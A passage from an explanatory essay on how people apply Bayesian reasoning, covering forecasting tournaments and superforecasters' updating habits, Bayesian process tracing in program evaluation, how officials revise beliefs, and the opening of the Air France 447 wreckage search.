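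The puzzles are fairly good evidence that many working analysts don't approximate Bayes' theorem when they have to combine explicit numbers. This counts against the idea that practitioners in general already do the calculation informally, though the best ones might, and the British sample was young and inexperienced. Mandel's tutorial suggests that a lack of training explains some of the weakness. The puzzles can't test whether listing the hypotheses, assessing the sources and estimating the numbers are harder than the calculation, because the experimenters did those steps in advance.

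Questions about real events whose outcomes will soon be known are a useful compromise. Forecasters have to find and judge the evidence themselves, and researchers can still score their forecasts.

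## How accurate forecasters revise their estimates

Forecasting tournaments provide the best field evidence on how people update their beliefs. Thousands of people assign probabilities to hundreds of events, revise them as news arrives, and are scored once the outcomes are known. The CIA's 1969 trial, by comparison, had six analysts forecasting one possible war, which did not occur.

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA ran a tournament in which five university-based groups forecast events that mattered to US intelligence agencies, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. In *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues credit the victory to training, careful thinking in teams and prediction markets, putting the best forecasters together, and the algorithms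 that combined everyone's answers.

### Scoring a forecast

The tournament used the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a forecaster who says an event is 90% likely to happen and so 10% likely not to. If it happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)², or 0.02. If it doesn't, the score is (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)², or 1.62. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 2, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.5.

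Squaring the differences between forecasts and outcomes removes the reward for exaggeration that Friedman and Zeckhauser found in simpler scoring schemes. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who believes an event is 90% likely can expect a score of 0.18 for reporting 90% and 0.20 for claiming to be certain.

Each forecast counted for every day until the forecaster changed it, and the organizers averaged the daily scores. Someone who noticed a development in March and revised at once therefore scored better than someone who didn't revise until May.

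### Training, teams and tracking

The project also ran experiments inside the tournament. In the first year, Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned 1,593 volunteers to about 45 minutes of training in probability, the same amount of training in thinking through scenarios, or no training. They also randomly assigned the volunteers to work alone, to work alone but see how others had answered, or to join a team of up to 25 people who could share articles and criticize one another's reasoning online.

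Training and teamwork both improved accuracy, and did so again in the second year. These are the second-year Brier scores, for questions that stayed open for at least a month:

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
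| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Teamwork improved accuracy more than training did. Team members who posted more comments also tended to be more accurate, though keen forecasters may both comment more and forecast better. The gains from training and teamwork remained after Mellers and colleagues controlled for how early people made their first forecast and how many forecasts they made on each question.

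The superforecasters were the 60 best performers of the first year, roughly the top 2%, whom the project put into five elite teams. The project called this grouping by ability "tracking." Superforecasters were about as accurate in a question's first week as untrained people working alone were in its last week. According to Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, about 70% of superforecasters kept that status from one year to the next, so their accuracy wasn't just luck.

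Mellers et al. (2015), in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions*, conclude that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created." But the experiment can't show how much the elite teams helped, because all 60 superforecasters were on such teams, which left no comparison group of equal ability.

### What the training taught

The training covered most of what informal Bayesian reasoning involves. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) report that trainees learned to find a comparison class, a set of similar past cases, and use its base rate. They learned to match the size of each revision to the strength of the new evidence. They also learned to average independent estimates, use statistical models and watch for common biases. From the third year, they received some political advice, such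 as to find out what the most powerful people involved want.

This training took at most an hour. Trained individuals' Brier scores were 10% to 12% better than untrained individuals' in the first two years and 6% or 7% better in the last two. Chang and colleagues left out anyone who had answered 30 questions or fewer, so a small part of the difference may reflect who dropped out.

It is hard to tell whether the Bayesian lessons produced these gains. In the first year, the scenario course improved individuals' forecasts by 11% and the probability course improved them by 10%. The scenario course mainly taught people to question assumptions and imagine best and worst cases, much as US analysts already learn to do. Its main lesson in probability was that the probabilities of all possible outcomes should add up to 100%. Mellers and colleagues did find the probability course somewhat better, but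 their comparison also included people in teams.

In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick a box to show which lessons they had used in explaining a forecast. Forecasts had an average score of 0.17 when the explanation cited comparison classes (580 explanations), compared with 0.37 when no box was ticked. The average was 0.44 when the explanation cited adjusting and updating (1,239 explanations), but ticking that box was unrelated to accuracy.

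Both results are hard to interpret. Kokotajlo suggests that questions with a good comparison class may be easier. People may also have ticked the updating box mostly when events had surprised them, in which case their earlier forecasts would have been poor whatever they did next. Chang and colleagues say that the lessons were meant to work together and that they couldn't measure each one's contribution with their design.

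### A forecast from base rate to revision

*Superforecasting* (2015), by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, describes how the best forecasters work. According to the extracts in Principus' *Philip Tetlock, Dan Gardner* (2022), superforecasters break a question into parts and start with the "outside view," which treats the case as one of many. They then consider what is special about the case, compare their opinion with other people's and with prediction markets, and combine all this into a precise probability. They revise that probability often, usually by a little.

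Suppose a forecaster is asked in July whether a prime minister will leave office by the end of December. She finds 50 prime ministers who were in a similar position, 4 of whom left within six months, which gives a base rate of 8%. This one has a small majority and a restless coalition partner, so she raises her estimate to 15%. The chance implied by a prediction market is 11%, and she settles on 12%. The next day a senior minister resigns in protest, and she raises her estimate to 20%.

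Her odds have risen from 12:88 to 20:80, a factor of about 1.8. In effect, she has judged such a resignation about 1.8 times as likely if the prime minister is on the way out as if he is staying, though she may never have thought of it that way. Any change between two probabilities other than 0% and 100% implies a likelihood ratio, even a change made on a whim.

A forecaster should also revise her estimate when nothing happens. Suppose she gives a prime minister a 20% chance of leaving office by a certain date, and half the remaining time passes without his leaving. If he was going to leave by that date, and was equally likely to go in any week, there was a 50% chance that he would still be in office now. If he was going to stay, he was certain to still be in office. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.5, and the probability that he leaves falls from 20% to 11%.

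### What top forecasters say they do

Tetlock says that top forecasters mostly don't use Bayes' theorem to calculate their revisions. His main example is Tim Minto, whom the anonymous *Superforecasting Notes* lists as the third season's best forecaster, with a Brier score of 0.15. Tetlock and Gardner write that Minto "knows Bayes' theorem but didn't use it even once" for his hundreds of revised forecasts (quoted in Gossett, 2020, *How the Good Judgment Project's Superforecasters Use Data to Make Predictions*). They call him a Bayesian who doesn't use Bayes' theorem, and they think the description fits most superforecasters.

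There are exceptions. Marc Koehler, a superforecaster who works for the company that grew out of the project, told Gossett that some of his colleagues build a computer simulation or a "Bayesian decision tree." AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, a summary of the research, claims that superforecasters often make explicit Bayesian calculations, which is hard to reconcile with the book's account of most of them.

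Minto and a teammate, Sandy Sillman, discussed the tournament in the comments on a review at Econlib (2015), and neither mentioned Bayes' theorem. Minto wondered whether discussion within teams had brought out good ideas that a prediction market would have missed, although he admitted that the evidence might reflect luck. Sillman, a retired atmospheric scientist, wrote that most superforecasters look for forecasts by real experts. For elections in places such as Guinea and Sierra Leone, the team had to read unfamiliar newspapers and work out which were factual, which had blind spots and which were partisan, a judgment they could not have derived from Bayes' theorem.

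### The size and frequency of revisions

People's accounts of their own thinking are weak evidence, but the tournament also recorded what they did. In *Small steps to accuracy* (2020), Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues studied 515 forecasters who worked alone and revised their forecasts on at least ten questions. For each person, they measured the number of different forecasts per question, the average size of the changes, and how often the person re-entered the same number. For example, someone who moves from 25% to 45% and then to 9% makes changes of 20 and 36 points, an average of 28. On average, people made one forecast and one revision per question, and the typical change was 20 points.

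The researchers divided each person's questions at random into two sets, measured habits on one set and accuracy on the other. Splitting the forecasters at the median for each habit gave these results:

| Revisions | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Small and frequent | 0.29 |
| Large and frequent | 0.37 |
| Small and infrequent | 0.39 |
| Large and infrequent | 0.43 |

Superforecasters in their elite teams made about five forecasts per question and changed them by an average of 11 percentage points. Within this group too, those who made smaller changes tended to be more accurate.

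Frequent revisions and small revisions are both associated with accuracy, but the reasons seem to differ. Frequent revisers' first forecasts were no better than anyone else's, but their last ones were much better. They also logged in more and clicked on more news links. People who made small revisions were more accurate mainly because their first forecasts were better and needed less correction.

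When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated the results with every revision up to 30% smaller, the final forecasts became up to 4% less accurate, so "make small changes" would be bad advice. Making the revisions 20% to 30% larger improved accuracy by only 0.3%. The forecasters were revising slightly too little, as Edwards would have expected, but by far less than the people in his poker-chip experiments.

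The mix of questions also favored small revisions. In 73% of the questions, timing mattered and the status quo held. On these, a forecaster who lowered the probability of change by a few points each month would have made frequent, small and mostly accurate revisions without reading any news. On the remaining questions, the relation between small revisions and accuracy was only about a third as strong and not statistically significant, though fewer forecasters had answered enough of them to be included.

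A small change in percentage points can reflect strong evidence. Going from 50% to 55% implies a likelihood ratio of 1.2, but going from 2% to 7% implies one of 3.7. Someone who mostly forecasts unlikely events can therefore make small revisions while reacting strongly to the news.

The correlation is therefore poor evidence that accurate people calculate, or even think about likelihoods. A stricter test measures how much their estimates move in total. If a Bayesian starts at 20% and ends up certain either way, the squared changes should add up, on average, to 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. A forecaster who jumped straight to the answer would rise 80 points a fifth of the time and fall 20 points the rest of the time, and the squares of those changes average 0.16. Taking smaller steps doesn't change the average.

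Most forecasters revised their estimates by more than the Bayesian benchmark. People who made large revisions exceeded it by 0.074 on average, but people who made small ones, the more accurate group, exceeded it by only 0.006. This is some evidence that the more accurate group revised as if they were Bayesian. It isn't conclusive, since a person who overreacts on some questions and underreacts on others can also match the benchmark on average.

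The same people could revise too little by one measure and move too much by another because the recalculation scored only their final forecasts, while the benchmark counts every movement, including jumps that a forecaster later reverses. They may have changed their estimates too much along the way and still ended with final forecasts that were slightly too cautious.

### Informal Bayesians, or well-informed people who work hard

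Pinker (2018) writes in *Enlightenment now* that superforecasters are Bayesian and use Bayes' rule tacitly. The best support is their use of base rates. Mellers and Tetlock gave superforecasters the kind of puzzle on which people usually ignore base rates. In an exchange Kokotajlo quotes, Mellers said that they combined the base rate with the details of the case a little more than other people do, and Tetlock added that they are "closer to Bayesians."

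The training results also fit this view. Trained forecasters made revisions that were 12% smaller, which statistically accounted for about 29% of the training's effect on accuracy (plausible range 9% to 55%). Atanasov and colleagues suggest that people who start from a base rate may give less weight to each new story.

The opposing view is that these forecasters are accurate because they work hard, find more information and average many opinions, and that calling them Bayesian adds nothing testable. In a talk published by Edge (2015), Tetlock named four big drivers of performance: getting the right people, letting them interact, training them, and using an algorithm that combined their forecasts and made the result more extreme. Only the training had much to do with Bayes' theorem. Commoncog's *How the Superforecasters Do It* cites research in which avoiding cognitive biases explained only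 about 25% of the improvement from the project's interventions. One superforecaster told Kokotajlo that he spent perhaps fifteen minutes a day making predictions and several hours reading news and listening to podcasts.

Effort doesn't explain everything, however. People who made small revisions were more accurate than others, even though they logged in less often and clicked on no more news links. They also scored higher on tests of abstract reasoning. The Bayesian description is testable, because the benchmark for total movement could have ruled it out, and more or less did for people who made large revisions.

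Tetlock claims in his book that commitment to belief updating and self-improvement predicts who becomes a superforecaster about three times as well as intelligence does. If true, this would favor the Bayesian view. Kokotajlo looked for the data behind the claim, or a definition of what Tetlock had measured, and found neither.

There is reasonably good evidence that accurate forecasters use base rates and revise by about the right amount. The evidence that they do this by asking how well the news fits each possible outcome is much weaker. Researchers could test this by having forecasters write down, before they revise, how likely the news would be under each outcome, then checking whether those answers predict the revisions. They could also randomly assign some forecasters to calculate their revisions with Bayes' theorem. The experiments by Mellers and Chang had no such group, so they can't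 show whether the formula would make good forecasters more accurate.

Applying these results to intelligence work also calls for caution. Mandel (2019), in a commentary on a prediction market for US intelligence analysts, points out that participants choose their questions and decide when to revise, while analysts usually have to answer a policymaker's questions by a deadline. The project's volunteers have the same freedom as the market's participants. Tournament questions also list the possible outcomes in advance, so forecasters aren't penalized for failing to think of one.

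### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Most questions in the IARPA tournament closed within a few months, but people who forecast the rest of the century have to wait much longer for a score. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to see whether argument could bring forecasters' estimates closer together before the outcomes were known. From June to October, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated the chances of events such as human extinction by 2100. They worked alone at first, then in teams, and later with members of the other group.

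Months of discussion barely narrowed the disagreement. At the end, the median expert put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the figures were 3% and 0.38%.

Bayesians with different priors should move closer together as they share evidence, provided they agree on what it shows. Odds based on 3% and 0.38% differ by a factor of about 8, so closing the gap would have taken strong evidence. Many participants had probably heard the other side's main arguments before, and hearing a familiar argument again provides almost no new evidence. They may also have disagreed about the likelihoods, so the same fact could change one group's estimate but not the other's.

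In 2025 the institute reported that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall on the short-term forecasts, which gives little reason to prefer either group's view of the long term. Both groups had underestimated the speed of AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given 8.6%. An AI system did so in July 2025. That result favors the experts by 3.7 to 1 on that question, but more accurate forecasts of AI progress are only indirect evidence about whether AI will cause human extinction.

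## Bayesian methods in program evaluation

Program evaluators usually know what happened and have to decide why. For example, school attendance may have risen after a government began paying poor families to send their children to school, but it might have risen anyway because the economy was improving. No later event settles the question, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for an evaluator's judgment as they can for a forecast once the outcome is known.

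### From experiments to process tracing

Evaluators answer such questions with an experiment when they can. They offer the payments in a random half of the villages and estimate the effect from the difference in attendance between the two halves. This doesn't work if the program is a campaign to change one ministry's policy, because there is no second ministry to compare. Experiments can also be too expensive or unethical, and some programs start too quickly for anyone to set one up.

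Evaluators usually begin with a theory of change, a step-by-step account of how the program is supposed to produce its result. For example, a think tank publishes a report, officials read it, and they adopt its recommendations. The evaluators check each step against documents and interviews. This can easily make the program look more effective than it was, because the think tank's staff want credit for the policy and the documents may fit another explanation just as well.

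Process tracing is a stricter version of the same check. The evaluator works out what traces each step should have left, looks for them, and asks whether they could have appeared without the program. *Process Tracing Method in Program Evaluation*, from the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, says the method's main advantage is in work that doesn't suit experiments, such as research, advocacy and policy dialogue. According to *Process tracing with Bayesian updating*, a guide from the International Institute for Environment and Development (IIED), the method can explain how a cause produced an effect but can't estimate an intervention's net effect.

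Process tracers have names for different kinds of evidence. A "smoking gun" strongly supports a claim if the evaluator finds it, but its absence proves little. A "hoop test" checks for evidence that should exist if the claim is true, so failing it counts heavily against the claim, while passing it counts less in the claim's favor. A "straw in the wind" is weak evidence either way. A "doubly decisive" test would settle the matter whatever the result, but evaluators very rarely find one. The Bayesian form of process tracing replaces these names with numbers.

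### One claim, step by step

Barbara Befani, an evaluation specialist, developed much of the method. Her *Diagnostic evaluation and Bayesian Updating* (2020) explains it using the example of an organization that wants to know whether its report influenced another institution's strategy.

The evaluator first has to make the claim precise. "We influenced the strategy" is too vague to test. "The institution used our report to write a background paper, which led to this section of its strategy" is better because, if it is true, certain documents should exist and resemble one another.

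The evaluator next sets a prior, normally 50% when there is no information either way. The evaluator then picks a possible trace, such as long passages of identical text in the report and the background paper, and estimates the probability of finding it if the claim is true (sensitivity) and if the claim is false (Type I error). Befani puts these at 50% and 5% for matching text.

If the matching text turns up, the probability of the claim becomes:

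0.50 × 0.50 ÷ (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.05) = 0.91

Here are the results for that trace and two others from the same example, taking each one separately:

| Trace | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Probability of the claim if found | Probability if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long passages of matching text (smoking gun) | 50% | 5% | 91% | 34% |
| Broadly similar content (hoop test) | 95% | 50% | 66% | 9% |
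| Early access to confidential drafts (straw in the wind) | 70% | 15% | 82% | 26% |

The last column is useful because evaluators looking for support tend to forget that failing to find it is also evidence. If the two documents don't even have broadly similar content, the claim is probably false.

The 50% prior is high for a claim this specific, even though it sounds neutral, because the institution may have read dozens of reports while writing its strategy. With a prior of 10%, the matching text would raise the probability to only 53%.

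### Four applications

Oxfam's *Effectiveness Review* used ordinary process tracing in January 2013 to evaluate a campaign for free universal health care in Ghana. Befani and Gavin Stedman-Bryce later reworked the evaluation to show what a Bayesian version might look like. BetterEvaluation's *Process tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation* summarizes the benefits they claimed in their 2017 article, including less confirmation bias, better theories of change and explicit criteria for collecting data. The Ghana case illustrates these benefits but can hardly prove them, because the original evaluators collected their data before anyone set the criteria.

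The method was part of the evaluation itself in Uganda, where Befani worked with colleagues at IIED to judge whether the Uganda Poverty and Conservation Learning Group had influenced policy. Befani cites this evaluation for the shortcut of treating a group of related documents and interviews as one piece of evidence with one pair of probabilities. Raimondo's *Getting Practical with Causal Mechanisms* cites it for the difference between absence of evidence and evidence of absence. Failing to find a trace counts against a claim only if the evaluator looked properly and the trace should have been there if the claim were true.

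Estelle Raimondo's team at the World Bank evaluated a program in the Dominican Republic in which people who received cash transfers reported problems with local schools and clinics, then met the service providers to agree on action plans. The team wanted to know whether this improved services, and divided the citizens' part of the process into four steps: getting information, organizing, taking action and meeting the providers.

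The team used Bayesian thinking to decide whom to interview. Staff who ran the meetings would probably praise them whether or not they worked, so only criticism from them would have been very informative. Praise from villagers who hadn't attended counted for more. The evaluators also obtained an audited database of action plans and visited schools and health centers to check whether problems marked "solved" really were. If a school's latrines had been repaired before the meeting, the meeting couldn't have caused the repair. On the first day the program brought a press delegation, and the team had to discard some of the interviews it did on camera.

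For most of the work, experts on citizen engagement "bet" on the strength of the evidence using a six-level verbal scale. For one step, the team tried assigning numerical probabilities, but found this tedious, sometimes counterproductive and very hard to explain to program staff. Raimondo doubts that the numbers made the finding more valid, and the team went back to informal Bayesian reasoning. It did so despite having the formula, access to experts and a ready-made scale, which is quite strong evidence that a lack of support is not the only obstacle.

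Raimondo gives a "wholehearted yes" when asking whether process tracing made the findings more trustworthy. The method also produced a practical recommendation that independent civil society groups, rather than program staff, should run the meetings. Raimondo is more pessimistic about using the full method elsewhere, because studying a single case takes intense preparation and most evaluations have to answer many questions at once.

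A causal chain is usually weaker than its weakest step, but the team reasoned that it was only as weak as that step, and the informal method may have hidden the error. If four independent steps each have a 90% probability of having worked, the probability that all four worked is 66%. Multiplying the probabilities shows this, while a verbal scale that rates each of the four findings "high confidence" can lead the reader to overestimate the probability that the whole chain worked.

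### Itad's 27 percent

The consultancy Itad used the full calculation between July 2021 and April 2022 to study whether British International Investment (BII), the UK government's development finance institution, had persuaded private investors to put money into projects abroad. Itad's *Bayesian Confidence Updating*, a blog post by Jessica Rust-Smith, describes what went wrong when the team tested two similar claims about the same investor. The claims were that BII had been influential in the decision to invest, and that it had been critical, meaning that the investor would not have gone ahead without it.

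One source described BII's role as influential and another as critical. The team counted each statement in favor of one claim and against the other, and both claims came out at 27%. Taken literally, these figures meant BII had probably been neither influential nor critical, although both sources had said it mattered. The team then dropped the claim that BII was critical and counted both statements as evidence that it was influential, which raised the probability of that claim to 76%.

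The error was in the likelihoods. If an investor would have stayed away without BII, then BII must have influenced the decision, so testimony that its role was critical should have raised the probability that it was influential. Perhaps the team meant "influential but not critical". The two claims would then be mutually exclusive, and their probabilities would add up to a 54% chance that BII had made some difference. Either way, it would have been wrong to conclude that BII had no effect.

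Itad recommends comparing each result with what the evaluators understand from the interviews and documents. That check caught a mistake here, but it also weakens one of the method's main safeguards, which is to set the probabilities before collecting evidence so that evaluators can't adjust them to get the answer they want. If a team rechecks its claims whenever a result looks wrong, and disappointing results look wrong more often, that bias can return.

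The team had similar trouble with rival explanations. It first wrote them in the form "another institution influenced the investor, and BII did not". The evidence often supported the first half but not the second, since an investor can listen to both institutions. The team eventually tested the two influences separately.

### How many evaluations, and at what cost

Nobody appears to have published a count of evaluations that use formal Bayesian updating. *Credible Explanations of Development Outcomes* (Befani, 2021) says the method has had few applications so far and illustrates it with six of them. *Process Tracing as a Practical Evaluation Method* (Wadeson, Monzani and Aston, 2020) compares six evaluations, but these used various forms of process tracing. In most completed evaluations that use process tracing, the evaluators did no calculations.

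These few cases are not independent. Befani worked on the Ghana and Uganda evaluations, Itad used Befani's calculation tool, and Raimondo's team adapted a scale from the Ghana article. Published accounts also tend to come from people who kept using the method. Befani recalls that others tried it, but not all of them persevered long enough to overcome the initial difficulties. Participants in training workshops tended to confuse hoop tests with smoking guns.

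Befani tells organizations that commission evaluations to expect a fairly steep learning curve and few experienced practitioners, but costs not much higher than those of traditional case studies. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group warns that fully applying process tracing, Bayesian or not, takes considerable time and resources. Both may be right, since a thorough case study is expensive too. Neither Raimondo nor Itad reports hours or a budget, so a commissioner can't work out how much the Bayesian calculation itself would add to the cost.

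### Related evidence and uncertain numbers

A typical evaluation produces dozens of interviews and documents, many of them connected. Befani calls such a collection an evidence package and considers it one of the most troublesome practical issues. Suppose each favorable interview is 60% likely if a claim is true and 40% likely if false. One interview raises a 50% prior to 60%, six independent ones raise it to 92%, and ten to over 98%. If the ten people are colleagues who have agreed on their answers, the figure should stay close to 60%.

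Interview answers can also be independent under only one of the two hypotheses. If the program worked, employees may feel relaxed and answer separately, but if it failed, they have more reason to agree on a positive story. Ten matching interviews are then fairly likely even if the program failed, and multiplying the ten individual probabilities for that case would understate how likely they are.

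In principle, the evaluator can estimate the chance of each item given all the items already seen. Befani has found this mostly impractical, because people's estimates change with the order in which they consider the items, even though the order shouldn't affect the result. The preferred remedy is to multiply the estimates only for items that are clearly independent and combine the rest into a single item, as in Uganda. This avoids the ordering problem, but someone still has to guess, without the help of a formula, how likely the combined item would be if the claim were false.

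Befani suggests that evaluators who dislike exact figures use ranges with verbal labels. "Highly confident" of finding the evidence if the claim is true means an 85% to 95% chance of finding it. "Reasonably certain" of not finding it if the claim is false means a 1% to 5% chance of finding it. The evaluator calculates the claim's probability for all four combinations of the end points. With a 50% prior, that probability lies between 94% and 99%, which corresponds to "reasonable certainty" that the claim is true. A cautious evaluator can report the label for the low end of the range, which here is "high confidence".

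These labels make the method easier to use, and the ranges show how much the answer depends on rough estimates. The width of a range can still be misleading if the prior is held fixed. Letting the prior vary between 20% and 50% gives a range of 81% to 99% from the same evidence. The range also doesn't correct for a mistaken judgment about the evidence. An evaluator who has forgotten that another organization published a similar report will set both the lower and upper bounds too low for the chance that the text would match without influence.

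Befani expects confirmation bias to lower the estimated chance of finding the evidence, both if the claim is true and if it is false. A low chance of finding it if the claim is false makes the evidence, when found, seem to support the claim more strongly, and a low chance of finding it if the claim is true makes a failed search count less against the claim. Low estimates should therefore raise suspicion when the client wants to confirm the claim.

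Befani also offers a table of rules for evaluators who can't estimate probabilities at all. Passing a smoking-gun test without failing a hoop test counts as strong support, for example, and passing one while failing the other counts as a contradiction. Contradictions are where the numbers help most. If the matching text turns up in the earlier example but the content isn't broadly similar, the two results cancel out exactly and leave the probability at 50%. With somewhat different figures, the same combination of labels leaves it at 13%:

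| | Smoking gun: chance if true / if false | Hoop test: chance if true / if false | Probability after finding the first and not the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 50% / 5% | 95% / 50% | 50% |
| Second version | 30% / 10% | 97% / 40% | 13% |

An evaluator using only the labels would call both cases "mixed evidence". But the advantage depends on being able to tell a 5% chance from a 10% chance, and people who can't may be better off admitting the evidence is mixed.

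### The dispute over Bayesian process tracing

Political scientists have also argued about Bayesian process tracing in their own field. Zaks (2020), in *Updating Bayesian(s)*, observed that the method had quickly become a frontier of qualitative research and challenged its supporters' strong claims. Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2021), in *Understanding Bayesianism*, replied that most of the doubts rested on misunderstandings.

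Zaks disagrees with Bennett and colleagues mainly about explanations that can be true together. Greed and grievance may both drive people to join a rebellion, but the usual calculation treats rival hypotheses as mutually exclusive. Zaks argues that scholars often want to show only that a factor also matters, and that treating such hypotheses as exclusive makes nearly every term in the equation wrong. Bennett and colleagues answer that the researcher should word the hypotheses more carefully. "Mainly greed", "mainly grievance", "each contributes separately" and "greedy leaders exploit aggrieved followers" exclude one another, even though the last two involve both causes. They also consider "grievance matters" too vague to test, because nobody can say how likely a piece of evidence would be if that hypothesis were true.

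This reply is mathematically right and would have helped Itad, but it makes the work harder. With three possible causes, there are seven combinations in which at least one matters, before anyone considers how they interact. Zaks accepted in a later response that the distinction was useful, but complained that the literature contained several ways to build combined hypotheses and no rule for choosing between them. Befani avoids the problem by comparing each claim only with its own opposite, so that two organizations can both have influenced the same policy. But "the claim is false" then becomes as broad a hypothesis as "no invasion" was for the analyst watching a border.

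Another objection concerns explanations that the researcher thinks of partway through a study. Suppose an evaluator has compared a think tank's influence with the ministry's own planning as explanations for a policy, and then learns that a foreign donor was also pressing for it. The evaluator could start the comparison between think tank and donor at even odds, or let the think tank keep the lead it has already gained. Zaks found both options unsatisfactory, because the first ignores what the evaluator has learned and the second risks counting evidence twice. Bennett and colleagues would set new prior odds based on what the evaluator knew before seeing any evidence, then judge all the old evidence again, because evidence that favored the think tank over the ministry may favor the donor even more.

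That rule prevents double counting if people can follow it, but the evaluator has already read the evidence and can't easily forget it while choosing the prior. The CIA team that replayed the Cuban missile crisis had a similar problem.

Zaks also worried about the number of comparisons that many hypotheses would require. The reply is convincing on this point, because each hypothesis only has to be compared with the same reference hypothesis. If the think tank explanation is twice as probable as ministry planning and four times as probable as donor pressure, and exactly one of the three is true, their probabilities are 57%, 29% and 14%, without any direct comparison of ministry planning with donor pressure.

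The most serious complaint is that researchers can follow the instructions and still become far too certain. Zaks demonstrated this with an invented murder that had two suspects, Adam and Bertrand. A witness saw Adam's car near the scene. A credit card receipt placed Bertrand at a restaurant elsewhere, but he had left a voicemail asking the victim to drop off some paperwork near the scene. The three hypotheses were that Adam acted alone, that Bertrand acted alone, and that Bertrand lured the victim to Adam. Starting from equal priors, Zaks calculated a 92% probability that the two had colluded, although nothing connected them.

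Most of that certainty comes from two inputs. Zaks judged the voicemail 12 times as likely if the men were colluding as if Adam acted alone, and gave both stories the same prior. If collusion had started out a tenth as likely, its final probability would have been 54%. The three stories also leave out every other possible killer, so the 92% applies only if one of them is true. The theorem isn't at fault, but this doesn't really answer Zaks, who wanted guidance that would stop a trained researcher from choosing such inputs.

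The example raised a smaller difficulty about evidence that seems irrelevant. Taken literally, the probability of finding Bertrand's restaurant receipt if Adam acted alone depends on how often Bertrand eats there. Bennett and colleagues say that a researcher should ask which hypothesis makes the evidence less surprising, rather than whether it is relevant. In Zaks's figures, the receipt is equally likely whether Adam acted alone or with Bertrand, so it doesn't favor either of those hypotheses over the other.

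Supporters have also argued that explicit numbers let reviewers catch bad judgments. Zaks replied that most reviewers know the subject but not the method. Program evaluations face the same problem, since the readers who know most about a program are usually its staff. In the Dominican Republic, program staff found the numbers hard to follow.

The two sides are closer than the exchange suggests. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, had already cautioned against explicit calculation where nobody can specify the probabilities unambiguously, which covers most qualitative research. They saw it mainly as a way to find exactly where scholars disagree and to train their intuition. Bennett has since advised evaluators to calculate only for one or a few of the strongest pieces of evidence. He considers explicit Bayesian process tracing promising but not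 yet proven to improve evaluations.

Researchers could test whether formal Bayesian updating makes evaluations more accurate. They could choose programs that experiments have already shown to have a large effect or none, remove the experimental results, and give the remaining documents and interviews to several teams. Some teams would use the full Bayesian calculation, some informal process tracing, and others an ordinary case study. If the teams that calculated came closer to the known results, commissioners would have a reason to pay for training in the method.

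### How officials revise their beliefs

A well-founded probability is of little use if the official who receives it draws the wrong conclusion. For *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville ran experiments with policymakers, practitioners and researchers at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops. Participants estimated a program's effect, saw evaluation results, and then revised their estimates. They gave more weight to results that were better than they had expected than to results that were worse, and they paid too little attention to how precise the results were.

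An official should revise an estimate more when a study is more precise. Suppose an official expects a program to raise school enrollment by 2 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and a study then reports a rise of 6 points. If the uncertainty in both is normally distributed, Bayes' theorem moves the official's estimate to 5.2 points when the study's standard error is 1 point, but only to 2.8 when it is 4 points. An official who moves to 4 points in both cases has reacted too little to the more precise study and too much to the less precise one.

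Bias toward good news is harder to correct with better statistics. Even if a program has no effect, chance will produce some favorable evaluations and some unfavorable ones. An official who accepts the favorable ones and discounts the unfavorable ones will become more optimistic about the program.

The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group recommends summarizing process-tracing results in Bayesian language because readers then know how much confidence to have in the conclusions. Vivalt and Coville's results are a reason to check whether readers use that information. Their participants saw statistical estimates, though, and a phrase such as "cautious confidence" might work better or worse than a confidence interval. An evaluator could find out by asking officials for their estimates before and after they read the report.

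## Two inquiries that carried out the full calculation

Program evaluators seldom find out whether their probabilities were right. The analysts who used Bayes' theorem to estimate where the wreckage of Air France Flight 447 lay got an answer because the next search began in the area they had rated most likely. Others have applied the theorem to the origin of COVID-19, with far more evidence, and they still disagree.

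### The search for Air France Flight 447

The aircraft disappeared over the Atlantic on June 1, 2009, while flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. Its last satellite message came about four minutes after its last reported position. The BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, concluded from this interval that the aircraft must have hit the water within 40 nautical miles of that position.

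That circle covers about 5,000 square nautical miles, and the wreck lay about 14,000 feet down. Ships first listened for the acoustic beacons on the two flight recorders, then searched parts of the sea floor with sonar in August 2009 and in April and May 2010. They found nothing. In July 2010 the BEA asked a team of search analysts to turn everything known, including the failed searches, into a probability map. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) describes how they did it.

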